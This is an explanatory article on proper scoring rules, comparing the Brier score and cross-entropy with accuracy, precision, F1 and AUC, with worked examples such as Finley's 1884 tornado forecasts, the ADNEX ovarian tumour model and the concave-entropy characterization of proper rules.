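# Proper scoring rules and threshold metrics: how accuracy, precision and cross-entropy judge probabilistic predictions

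## Probabilities, thresholds and two kinds of metric

A proper scoring rule grades probability forecasts so that forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. The best-known examples are the Brier score and cross-entropy, also called log loss or the logarithmic score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus, another such site, uses the logarithmic score. The main alternative is to turn each probability into a yes or a no and count the mistakes, as accuracy, precision and recall do.

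In machine learning, counting mistakes is far more common than scoring probabilities. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to record how 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences evaluated their yes-or-no classifiers. Accuracy was the most common metric at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and at FAccT, which deals with fairness and accountability, with a share above 50% at both. The Brier score stayed below 15% and log loss below 5%. The language model will have misread some papers, but probably not enough to close a gap that wide.

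### From a probability to a label

A probabilistic forecast is the probability, p, that a forecaster or model reports for an event. The outcome, y, is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecast is meaningful only if the event is precisely defined. For instance, Wilks explains in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts* that "a 70% chance of rain" in an American forecast means a 70% chance of at least 0.01 inches of precipitation at a specific measuring point within the forecast period.

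People who use forecasts often have to act on them, and an action is usually all or nothing. A threshold t converts the predicted probability p into a label, which is "yes" if p is at or above t and "no" otherwise. Mathematically, t doesn't have to be 0.5, though many people use that value without thinking about it. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. They are commonly advised to choose advanced surgery when the probability is 10% or higher, because failing to operate properly on a cancer does much more harm than an unnecessarily large operation.

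Each case with a label and an outcome falls into one of four cells. A "yes" is a hit if the event happened and a false alarm if it did not. A "no" is a miss if the event happened and a correct negative if it did not. The confusion matrix is the two-by-two table that counts the cases in each cell. A threshold metric is any metric that can be computed from these labels and outcomes alone.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

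The standard cautionary example is older than the computer. In the spring of 1884 Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued tornado forecasts for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, twice a day, each one describing conditions as favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. Finley gave no probabilities, only labels. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the published results into a single table:

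| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tornado forecast** | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| **No tornado forecast** | 23 misses | 2,680 correct negatives | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct. Precision is the share of "yes" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of actual events that were labelled "yes". F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low whenever either is low. The last column below gives the same metrics for someone who never forecasts a tornado.

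| Metric | Formula | Finley | Never "tornado" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (hits + correct negatives) / all cases | 2,708 / 2,803 = 96.6% | 2,752 / 2,803 = 98.2% |
| Precision | hits / (hits + false alarms) | 28 / 100 = 28% | undefined (0 / 0) |
| Recall | hits / (hits + misses) | 28 / 51 = 55% | 0% |
| F1 | 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses) | 56 / 151 = 37% | 0% |

Names vary between fields. Medical papers call precision "positive predictive value" and recall "sensitivity". Meteorologists call recall the "probability of detection" and often report the false alarm ratio, which is one minus precision. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, gives a ratio of 72% for Finley's forecasts.

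Two months after Finley's paper, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster could reach 98.2% accuracy by never forecasting a tornado. That forecaster would make 51 errors, one for each tornado, whereas Finley made 95 (72 false alarms and 23 misses). Accuracy counts a false alarm and a miss equally, so Finley's 28 correct warnings did not make up for his 72 false alarms. People living in those districts would probably have considered a miss worse than a false alarm.

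Agreeing on a replacement was harder. Gilbert first divided the hits by all the cases in which a tornado was either forecast or observed, which gives 28/123, or 23%. This ratio leaves out the 2,680 correct negatives, as F1 does, and always ranks forecasters in the same order as F1. Gilbert was dissatisfied because its value depends on how common the event is, so he subtracted the hits that random guessing would produce, which gave Finley a score of 0.22. The logician C. S. Peirce proposed a measure that gave 0.52. M. H. Doolittle, a mathematician, started from the product of what are now called precision and recall, corrected it for chance and got 0.14. All three measures equal 1 for perfect forecasts, and all three scores are for the same 2,803 labels. Finley also warned that the tornado reports were incomplete, so a few of the false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported.

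### What a threshold throws away

Finley's labels don't show how confident he was in each forecast. Tornadoes occurred in only 1.8% of the cases. Suppose a far better forecaster could separate days with a 20% risk from days with a 0.1% risk. Both probabilities are below 0.5, so at that cut-off this forecaster would give the same labels as someone who never forecasts a tornado, and would get the same score on every threshold metric.

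The choice of cut-off also changes the grade of a forecaster whose probabilities stay the same. Wilks sets out a hypothetical series of forecasts, running from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, in which bad weather occurs 30% of the time and each stated probability matches the real frequency. Applying two thresholds to that series gives these results:

| Threshold | Share of "yes" labels | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
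|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 45% | 78% | 59% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 82% | 71% | 71% |

The forecaster has the same information in both rows. Whether 78% accuracy with few misses is better than 82% with more misses depends on how much harm a miss does. Wilks argues that a forecaster who issues only labels in effect decides this for users without knowing their circumstances.

### Scoring the probability itself

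A scoring rule avoids the cut-off. It assigns a loss to the reported probability once the outcome is known, and the losses are then averaged over all n forecasts. With ln for the natural logarithm, and lower values being better, the two main rules are:

Cross-entropy = −(1/n) Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − y)²

Because y is either 0 or 1, one of the two terms in the bracket of the cross-entropy formula is always zero, so the formula reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

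Take a forecast of a 70% chance of rain. If it rains, the cross-entropy is −ln 0.7 = 0.357 and the Brier score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it stays dry, the cross-entropy is −ln 0.3 = 1.204 and the Brier score is 0.7² = 0.49. With a threshold of 0.5 the forecast becomes "rain", and the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, comes to 0 on the wet day and 1 on the dry day. It would come to exactly the same for a forecast of 51% or of 99%. (The average zero-one loss is one minus accuracy.)

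### Calibration and resolution

Only a series of forecasts can show whether a forecaster's probabilities deserve trust, because a single dry day does not show that a 70% forecast of rain was wrong. Two separate properties matter, calibration and resolution. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 70% of the events that a forecaster puts at 70% should happen. Resolution is how well the forecaster separates cases in which the event is likely from cases in which it is not.

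*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) illustrates both resolution and calibration with 85 rain forecasts, grouped into five bands, each 20 percentage points wide. From the lowest band to the highest, it rained 7%, 10%, 29%, 40% and 50% of the time. The forecasts had real resolution, since rain was about seven times as frequent in the top band as in the bottom one. Their calibration was poor, because rain came less often than forecast in every band except the lowest. The percentages are rough with so few forecasts in each band, but the pattern is fairly clear.

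A forecaster can have perfect calibration and no resolution. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the days when rain is more likely. Brier worked through an example of ten forecasts, with rain on three occasions. Saying 30% each time would have given a Brier score of 0.21, while the actual forecasts, which varied, scored just under 0.10.

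### Proper, strictly proper and improper

Let q be the event's true probability, or the forecaster's real belief about it, and let S(p, y) be the loss for reporting p when the outcome is y. The event happens with probability q, so the expected loss from reporting p is

L(p, q) = q S(p, 1) + (1 − q) S(p, 0).

The scoring rule is proper if

L(q, q) ≤ L(p, q) for every p and every q.

This means no report has a lower expected loss than the honest one. The rule is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q, so that the honest report is the single best one. A metric is improper if, for some q, a report other than q has a better expected score.

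Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%. Under the Brier score, reporting 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 0.9 raises it to 0.25, and claiming certainty raises it to 0.30. The Brier score is proper, which means that reporting one's true belief minimizes the expected loss, but not necessarily the loss on a given day. If it rains, the loss is 0.01 for a report of 0.9 and 0.09 for a report of 0.7.

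The word "strictly" matters because a rule can be proper and still be useless. A rule that gave every forecaster a loss of 1, whatever they said and whatever happened, would be proper, since no one could improve their score by misreporting their probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues call a measure "semi-proper" when the correct probabilities achieve the best expected value but other probabilities do too. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is semi-proper, while precision is improper.

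### Where the idea came from, and some traps in the vocabulary

Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters who knew how their work would be graded were tempted to forecast for the grade. Brier called this "hedging" or "playing the system". Under the new score, a forecaster who wrote down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them was "fooling nobody but himself". I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, John McCarthy was the first to state the concept of propriety clearly, in 1956. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, say that Winkler and Murphy apparently coined the term in 1968, and trace the general idea back at least to Good.

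Papers differ on whether a higher or lower score is better. Gneiting and Raftery treat a score as a reward, so higher is better and the inequality above is reversed. Waghmare and Ziegel treat it as a loss and report that most of the more recent literature does the same. A logarithmic score of −0.357 in one paper and 0.357 in another may therefore describe the same forecast. Brier scores can also differ in scale. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly twice the version given here. Anyone comparing scores from two papers should first check the sign convention and, for Brier scores, the formula.

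"Accuracy" is also ambiguous. In machine learning it means the share of correct labels. Meteorologists also use the word for what the Brier score measures, as Wilson does in the course slides *Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts*. Philosophers who write about degrees of belief use it in a similar sense, calling a person's beliefs accurate to the extent that they are close to the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Their arguments that accuracy favours honest probabilities are usually about strictly proper scores and do not carry over to the share of correct labels.

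## How to test whether a metric is proper

The definition of propriety is also a recipe for checking it. Anyone with a metric in hand can run the check on paper or in a spreadsheet:

1. Fix a belief q, say 0.6.
2. Write down the expected loss L(p, q) of every possible report p.
3. Find the report, or reports, with the lowest expected loss.
4. See whether q is one of them, as propriety requires, and whether it is the only one, as strict propriety requires. Then repeat with other values of q.

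If a report other than q has a better expected score for even one value of q, the metric is improper. For metrics where higher is better, such as accuracy or F1, the best report is the one with the highest expected score.

Testing one or two easy values of q is not enough, because *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) states the condition for every distribution a forecaster might believe in, not only for those that put all the probability on one outcome. Beliefs of 0 and 1 are weak tests, because a forecaster who is sure of rain can hardly do better than report 100% under any sensible metric. All the failures below involve beliefs between 0 and 1.

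A computer can do the second and third steps by trying values of p from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A single counterexample proves that the metric is improper, but finding none doesn't prove that it is proper, because a failure might lie between the grid points.

The inequality concerns the forecaster's honesty when q is their belief, and their knowledge when q is the event's true probability. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a page of teaching notes, has an exercise in which Alice and Babur forecast the same long series of independent events. Alice reports the true probability and Babur reports something else. Under a strictly proper rule, Alice will have the lower average loss in the long run, but a rule that is merely proper doesn't guarantee this. For example, if the true probability is 60% and Babur always says 90%, they have identical accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, however long the series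 is.

### Cross-entropy and the Brier score

The expected cross-entropy of a report p is

L(p, q) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

Differentiating with respect to p gives

dL/dp = −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (p − q) / [p(1 − p)].

The denominator is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so the sign of the derivative depends only on p − q. The expected loss falls while p is below q, is lowest at p = q and then rises. The signs on either side matter because a derivative of zero could also mark a maximum. When q is 0 or 1, one of the two terms drops out and the best report is again q, with a loss of zero. Cross-entropy is therefore strictly proper.

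The Brier score doesn't even need calculus. Its expected loss, q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², rearranges to

L(p, q) = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster can't influence the first term, and the second is zero only when p = q. So the Brier score is strictly proper too, as Waghmare and Ziegel state. Reporting a probability 10 percentage points away from what the forecaster believes worsens the expected Brier score by 0.01, whatever that belief is.

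### Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, and at other thresholds

For accuracy, the test can use the zero-one loss. A "yes" is wrong with probability 1 − q and a "no" with probability q, so the expected loss can only be 1 − q or q.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and q is 0.6. Every report from 0.5 upwards has an expected loss of 0.4, and every report below 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.6. The honest report is one of the best, but so are 0.51 and 0.99. The same holds at every other q, because an honest report always produces the better label, which is "yes" when q is above 0.5 and "no" when q is below it. At q = 0.5 both labels have the same expected loss. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is therefore proper but not strictly proper, and Gneiting and Raftery classify it the same way. They extend the result to more than two outcomes, where a forecast earns the point if the outcome it makes most probable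 happens, and part of a point if several outcomes tie for most probable.

If the threshold moves to 0.7 and q stays at 0.6, an honest report falls below the threshold and becomes a "no", with an expected loss of 0.6. Exaggerating to 0.7 turns it into a "yes", with an expected loss of 0.4. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.7 is improper because the forecaster gains by exaggerating whenever q lies between 0.5 and 0.7.

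When the threshold is below 0.5, understating a probability can raise expected accuracy. For example, doctors commonly use a 10% threshold with ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. If the model correctly reports a 20% probability of cancer for a patient, doctors send her to advanced surgery, and accuracy counts that as a mistake with probability 0.8. If it reports 5% for the same patient, the probability of a mistake is only 0.2. A model with perfect probabilities would have higher expected accuracy if it reported less than 10% for every patient whose true risk is between 10% and 50%.

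The same effect appears in real data. Van Calster and colleagues evaluated the ADNEX model on 894 women and found 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied. They then recalibrated the model by adjusting its probabilities to fit the observed frequencies without changing the order of the patients. The Brier score improved from 0.133 to 0.118, and their log-likelihoods imply that cross-entropy fell from about 0.41 to 0.38 per patient. At the 10% threshold, however, accuracy and F1 got worse. Recall rose, but the higher probabilities also produced more false alarms. The fall in cross-entropy is unsurprising because the researchers fitted the adjustment to the same women on whom they tested it. The drop in accuracy is more informative, because anyone choosing between the two versions by accuracy would have kept the one that understated the risk of cancer.

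### Charging different amounts for false alarms and misses

The problem at 0.7 is that the threshold doesn't match the penalties. Zero-one loss penalizes both kinds of mistake equally, so the sensible threshold is 0.5. Unequal penalties call for other thresholds, which can be found with a short calculation.

Let a false alarm cost a and a miss cost b. A "yes" has an expected loss of a(1 − q) and a "no" has an expected loss of bq. "Yes" is at least as good when

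a(1 − q) ≤ bq, or equivalently q ≥ a/(a + b).

Honest reports produce a "yes" when q ≥ t. For the two conditions to agree at every q, t must equal the cost ratio c = a/(a + b), which is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs. Multiplying both costs by the same positive number leaves c unchanged, so they can be scaled to add up to 1. A false alarm then costs t and a miss costs 1 − t.

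With these penalties, the expected loss of "yes" minus that of "no" is t(1 − q) − (1 − t)q = t − q, so "yes" is better exactly when q is above t. In the example with t = 0.7 and q = 0.6, an honest report now has an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and an exaggerated one has 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. At t = 0.5 both penalties are 0.5, so the loss is half the zero-one loss.

The cost-weighted loss is proper at its own threshold but still not strictly proper, because every report on the same side of t gets the same loss. Parry (2016), in *Linear scoring rules for probabilistic binary classification*, shows that a proper scoring rule can be built for any misclassification costs a user specifies, so there is no need to accept equal costs for the sake of propriety. For ADNEX the 10% threshold goes with a charge of 0.1 for an unnecessary advanced operation and 0.9 for a missed cancer, a ratio of one to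 nine. Van Calster and colleagues give this as the reason why accuracy and its relatives fail at such thresholds: choosing a threshold implies a view about costs, and the metrics then leave those costs out. (Cost-weighted losses are also useful for judging decisions, which is a separate subject.)

### Absolute error is smooth and still improper

A metric can be improper even without a jump at a threshold like accuracy's. The absolute error, |p − y|, is an example. A small change in the forecast always makes a small change in the loss, and a forecast closer to the outcome always gets a lower loss. It resembles the Brier score, which squares the same difference.

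It fails the test anyway. The expected loss is

L(p, q) = q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + (1 − 2q)p,

which is a straight line in p. A sloping straight line has its lowest point at one end. If q is above 0.5 the line slopes down and the best report is 1, and if q is below 0.5 the best report is 0. With q = 0.6, honesty has an expected loss of 0.48 and claiming certainty has one of 0.40. A forecaster graded on absolute error should never admit to any doubt, except when q is exactly 0.5 and every report does equally well.

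The same flaw affects the average probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. For a yes-or-no event, that probability is one minus the absolute error, so both metrics rank forecasters identically. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) lists both as improper rules with the same best report. Taking the logarithm of each probability before averaging turns the metric into cross-entropy, which is strictly proper because an overconfident forecaster then loses more overall when the outcome they favored doesn't happen than they gain when it does.

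The table gives the expected loss of five reports when q = 0.6, with the lowest figures in each row in bold.

| Loss | p = 0.4 | p = 0.6 (honest) | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.754 | **0.673** | 0.696 | 0.984 | infinite |
| Brier score | 0.28 | **0.24** | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Zero-one, t = 0.5 | 0.6 | **0.4** | **0.4** | **0.4** | **0.4** |
| Zero-one, t = 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.4** | **0.4** | **0.4** |
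| Cost-weighted, t = 0.7 | **0.18** | **0.18** | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Absolute error | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.42 | **0.40** |

A metric's smoothness doesn't determine whether it is proper. Zero-one loss at 0.5 is proper even though it jumps at the threshold, and absolute error is smooth but improper. Brehmer and Gneiting show that replacing each forecast with the report that would do best under absolute error turns absolute error into the zero-one loss at 0.5. This is a special case of a general construction that Dawid and others studied.

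### Precision and recall

Precision, recall and F1 need a different version of the test, because none of them is an average of losses on single cases. Precision divides the hits by the number of "yes" labels, so the value of one more "yes" depends on all the others. The test therefore has to compare reports for the whole set of cases. For a given list of true probabilities, it checks whether some other set of reports gives a better expected value of the metric than reporting all the probabilities honestly.

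A forecaster faces four cases with true probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, and the threshold for a "yes" label is 0.5. Honest reports give three "yes" labels and an expected precision of (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.70. If the forecaster reports 0.4 for the two middle cases, only the first is labelled "yes" and the expected precision rises to 0.90. But two events that were more likely than not are now labelled "no", and the expected number of true positives has dropped from 2.1 to 0.9.

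Expected precision is the average true probability of the cases labeled "yes", so removing any case below that average raises it. Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the forecaster still gains by dropping the less likely cases whenever the honest "yes" cases have unequal probabilities. Fixing the number of "yes" labels in advance helps, although only the order of the reported probabilities then matters. For example, an inspector who will visit exactly 50 restaurants maximizes expected precision by choosing the 50 with the highest true probabilities of a violation, and honest reports put those at the top of the list.

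Recall has the opposite problem, because calling everything "yes" gives perfect recall whenever at least one event happens. In the four-case example, honest reporting classifies the last case as "no", so recall falls below 100% if that event happens, which it does 30% of the time. Reporting 0.5 instead of 0.3 would avoid this and would never lower recall, because recall ignores false alarms.

### F1 and half of the best F1

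Precision and recall each give the forecaster a reason to misreport, and combining them in F1 doesn't remove the incentive. If every case in a large population has a true probability of 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, honest reports produce no "yes" labels, so there are no hits and F1 is 0, the lowest possible score. If the forecaster doubles every report to 0.6 without any new information, every case gets a "yes", precision is 0.3, recall is 1 and F1 rises to 2 × 0.3/1.3 = 0.46.

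Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, found the general rule behind this example. When the probabilities are calibrated, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1. They proved it by comparing F1 when a small group of cases is labelled "yes" with F1 when it is not. For large populations, the proof takes only a few lines.

Let h be the expected number of hits, m the number of "yes" labels and e the expected number of events. The denominator of F1, which is twice the hits plus the false alarms plus the misses, equals m + e. So

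F = 2h/(m + e).

Now give a "yes" to one more case, with probability q. The numerator grows by 2q on average and the denominator grows by 1, since the number of events doesn't depend on the labels. The new value is

(2h + 2q)/(m + e + 1).

Adding 2q to the top of a fraction F and 1 to the bottom raises F exactly when 2q > F, so an extra "yes" raises F1 if q > F/2. When F1 is at its maximum, every case with q above F/2 has a "yes" and every case with q below F/2 has a "no", because otherwise changing a label would raise F1 further.

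In the population where every q is 0.3, the best F1 is 0.46 and the best threshold is half that, 0.23. Every case lies above this threshold, which agrees with the direct calculation. Because F1 can't exceed 1, the best threshold can't exceed 0.5, and it comes close to 0.5 only if the forecaster can separate events from non-events almost perfectly. Computing F1 at the default threshold of 0.5 gives all other forecasters a reason to exaggerate.

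Lipton and colleagues point out that the best label for a case under F1 depends on which other cases are in the same batch. In their example, a case with a probability of 0.1 should get a "yes" if that is the highest probability in its batch. In a large batch where all the others have a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is close to 2/3 and the threshold is close to 1/3, so the same case should get a "no".

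They also prove that a classifier with no information, which gives every case the same probability, gets its best expected F1 by labelling everything "yes", however rare the event is. This matters for systems that attach many labels at once. Their example is tagging biomedical articles from a vocabulary of 26,853 terms, with F1 computed for each term and then averaged. If the system loses the features that predict a rare term, it maximizes the average by attaching that term to articles frequently, which few librarians would want.

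Flores, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Pandora's Regret*, reach a similar result for classifiers that must pick one of several classes. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores. Under this metric, the best choice for a new case depends on each class's probability minus half of that class's current F1, so a class becomes more attractive to predict if the classifier has done badly on it so far. They conclude that macro-F1 isn't proper, because the best report for one case depends on the results for other cases.

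Van Calster and colleagues call F1 semi-proper when the threshold equals the prevalence, the share of all cases in which the event happens. That is true when every q is 0.3, but not in general. Suppose a large population has three equal groups with true probabilities of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.15, so that the prevalence is 0.5. At a threshold of 0.5, honest reports give a "yes" only to the first group, and F1 is 0.72. Exaggerating the middle group's 0.45 to 0.5 raises F1 to 0.77. The rule of Lipton and colleagues gives the correct threshold, half of 0.77, or about 0.39. An evaluator can't know that number before seeing how good the forecasts are, so no threshold fixed in advance will make F1 proper for all populations.

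A skill score divides a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the largest improvement possible. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such scores are generally improper even if the underlying scoring rule is proper, because the denominator depends on which events happen. The problem is extreme for a single forecast. If the reference forecast is 10% and the forecaster believes the probability is 30%, they maximize their expected Brier skill score by reporting about 0.5%. Real skill scores cover many forecasts, and Gneiting and Raftery cite work by Murphy showing that the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. This is probably why Van Calster and colleagues list the Brier skill score as strictly proper.

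### AUC ignores everything except the order

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, does not require a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the event happened has a higher reported probability than a randomly chosen case in which it did not, with ties counting as half. AUC depends only on the order of the reported probabilities, so any distortion that preserves the order leaves it unchanged. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would not affect its AUC, although doctors following the 10% threshold would never choose advanced surgery. Recalibration left the AUC at 0.911.

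AUC therefore can't be strictly proper for probabilities, and it isn't always proper for rankings either. According to *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (Byrne, 2015), ranking cases by their true probabilities gives the highest expected AUC if the outcomes are independent or the number of events is known in advance. Otherwise, another ranking can have a higher expected AUC. Byrne constructs an example with four linked events: the first two happen together with probability 1/2, the third happens alone with probability 7/16, and the fourth happens alone with probability 1/16. Ranking them by true probability gives an expected AUC of 31/48, but moving the third event to the top raises it to 33/48. Byrne calls the example "rather contrived", and for most test sets the more serious limitation is that AUC doesn't measure calibration.

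### The dispute over whether accuracy is "improper"

Textbooks, blogs and papers contradict each other on whether accuracy is a proper scoring rule. The statistician Frank Harrell argues against accuracy in *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules*. One of his objections is that accuracy jumps at the threshold, so moving a prediction from 0.0001 below the cut-off to 0.0001 above it changes whether a whole case counts as correct. He also objects that accuracy can favour a model with the wrong predictors and weights, and illustrates this with simulated patients.

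Brehmer and Gneiting replied in 2018 that the zero-one loss is proper, "contrary to recent claims of impropriety in the blogosphere", and cited Harrell's page in a footnote as an example. Their argument is the calculation above for a threshold of 0.5, where no report has a lower expected loss than the honest one. But in the same passage they also said that accuracy has "serious limitations" and that Harrell has argued this persuasively.

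Harrell's page now says that accuracy is "not a strictly proper scoring rule", which is correct at every threshold. But the title and some later sentences still use the word "improper", so a reader can quote the page in support of either position.

The four-step test applies to accuracy once someone states the threshold that turns probabilities into labels, because every pair of a reported probability and an outcome then has a definite loss. Labels alone can't be tested for honesty about probabilities. Flores and colleagues say accuracy isn't a scoring rule, because it takes labels rather than probabilities as input, and call it a "decision metric". They also describe it as proper but not strictly proper when people use it to rank probability forecasts, which is compatible with the first description because ranking forecasts by accuracy requires a threshold.

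Most of the disagreement over whether accuracy is proper comes from not stating the threshold. Accuracy at 0.5 is proper by definition, as Brehmer and Gneiting say, and calling it improper is a mathematical mistake. Harrell is right about the practical point, since accuracy at 0.5 gives a forecaster who believes 60% no reason to report that rather than 99%. At any other threshold accuracy is improper, and Van Calster and colleagues mark it that way in their list of 32 measures for this reason. In medicine, misses and false alarms seldom do equal harm, so 0.5 is rarely the threshold doctors need and "improper" is usually the correct label. Machine-learning papers mostly report accuracy at 0.5 or for the most probable class, which is proper but not strictly proper.

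## What all proper scoring rules have in common

The four-step test can confirm that individual metrics such as cross-entropy and the Brier score are proper, but it doesn't show how to find other proper rules or what they have in common. Statisticians have three general descriptions of proper rules, based on curves, decisions and thresholds. For yes-or-no events, all three cover essentially the same set of rules, and each gives a different explanation of why accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is proper but not strictly proper.

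### Every proper rule comes from a concave curve

A scoring rule's generalised entropy, H(q) = L(q, q), is the expected loss of an honest forecaster whose belief is q. It measures how uncertain an event is, on the rule's own scale. Under the Brier score, for example, H(q) = q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for an event with probability 0.5 and 0 for a certain one.

Under a proper rule, H is concave, which means that a straight line joining two points on its graph never rises above the graph. Suppose a coin toss decides whether tomorrow's chance of rain is 20% or 80%. A forecaster who has seen the coin can report the actual chance and expects a Brier score of 0.16 either way. One who hasn't seen it should report 50% and expects 0.25. Under any proper rule, the informed forecaster can't expect to do worse, because honest reports of 20% and 80% are at least as good as reporting 50% both times. So H(0.5)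 is at least the average of H(0.2) and H(0.8). Waghmare and Ziegel use the same argument to prove concavity in general.

More surprisingly, the converse holds too. Any concave curve produces a proper scoring rule, through the formulas

S(p, 1) = H(p) + (1 − p)H′(p) if the event happens,

S(p, 0) = H(p) − pH′(p) if it does not,

where H′(p) is the slope of the curve at p. Gneiting and Raftery prove that a regular scoring rule is proper exactly when it has this form for some concave H, and strictly proper exactly when H is strictly concave, meaning that its graph has no straight segments. "Regular" is a mild condition. All losses must be finite, except that a forecaster who gave a probability of zero to what then happened may receive an infinite loss.

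The formulas are easier to remember as the tangent line to the graph of H at the reported probability p. The line's height at 1 is the loss if the event happens, and its height at 0 is the loss if it doesn't. For the Brier score and a report of 0.7, the curve has height 0.21 and slope −0.4, so the tangent line has height 0.21 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.09 at 1 and 0.21 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.49 at 0. These are the Brier scores for a 70% forecast of rain when it rains and when it doesn't.

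The picture also contains the proof. Weighting the two formulas by q and 1 − q gives

L(p, q) = H(p) + (q − p)H′(p),

which is the height of the ruler at q. A concave curve never rises above a line that touches it in this way, so L(p, q) is at least H(q). An honest forecaster lays the ruler against the curve at q itself and gets exactly H(q). For the other direction, start from any proper rule and hold the report p fixed. The expected loss qS(p, 1) + (1 − q)S(p, 0) is then a straight line in q. Because the rule is proper, this line never falls below H, and it meets H at q = p. It must therefore be the ruler, and its heights at the two edges are the two losses.

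If the curve bends everywhere, each tangent line touches it at only one point, and any report that differs from the forecaster's belief has a strictly higher expected loss. If part of the curve is straight, the same tangent line runs along that whole part, so all the reports there have the same pair of losses.

The theorem took about fifty years to reach this form. John McCarthy stated a version in 1956 without proofs. He treated scores as rewards, which turns the curve upside down, and wrote that "any convex function of a set of probabilities may serve". L. J. Savage proved a version in 1971. According to Waggoner (2021), in *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals*, Savage deliberately excluded the logarithmic score because it can be infinite. That score comes from Shannon's entropy curve, which is vertical at 0 and 1, so the ruler has no finite slope there. Gneiting and Raftery allowed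 for infinite losses and covered forecasts with many possible outcomes and forecasts of continuous quantities. With three outcomes, the curve becomes a dome and the ruler a flat board resting on it.

### Cross-entropy, the Brier score and zero-one loss as curves

Cross-entropy comes from Shannon entropy, the measure of uncertainty used in information theory:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), with slope H′(p) = ln(1 − p) − ln p.

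Putting these into the formula for an event that happens gives

S(p, 1) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) − (1 − p) ln p.

The two middle terms cancel and the others add up to −ln p. The same steps give −ln(1 − p) when the event doesn't happen.

For the Brier score, H(p) = p(1 − p) and H′(p) = 1 − 2p. Therefore

S(p, 1) = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)(1 − 2p) = (1 − p)(1 − p) = (1 − p)²,

S(p, 0) = p(1 − p) − p(1 − 2p) = p².

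Zero-one loss at a threshold of 0.5 comes from H(p) = min(p, 1 − p), because an honest forecaster gives the more likely label and is wrong with the smaller of the two probabilities. Below 0.5, H(p) = p and the slope is 1, so the loss is p + (1 − p) = 1 if the event happens and p − p = 0 if it doesn't, as expected for the label "no". Above 0.5, H(p) = 1 − p and the slope is −1, and the losses swap to 0 and 1. The rule is proper because H is concave, but 0.51 and 0.99 get the same loss because H is a straight line between 0.5 and 1.

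At the peak, a ruler can balance at any slope from −1 to 1. A slope of −1 gives the losses for "yes", matching the convention that a forecast exactly at the threshold becomes a "yes". A slope of 0 gives a loss of one half whatever the outcome, which corresponds to Gneiting and Raftery's practice of splitting the point when outcomes tie. Waggoner proves that every slope in this range gives a proper rule. If H is smooth, there is no choice of slope, so for yes-or-no events H determines the losses at every forecast strictly between 0 and 1. Ovcharov (2018), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Proper Scoring Rules*, studies how far this uniqueness extends to forecasts of continuous quantities, where even defining "slope" requires care.

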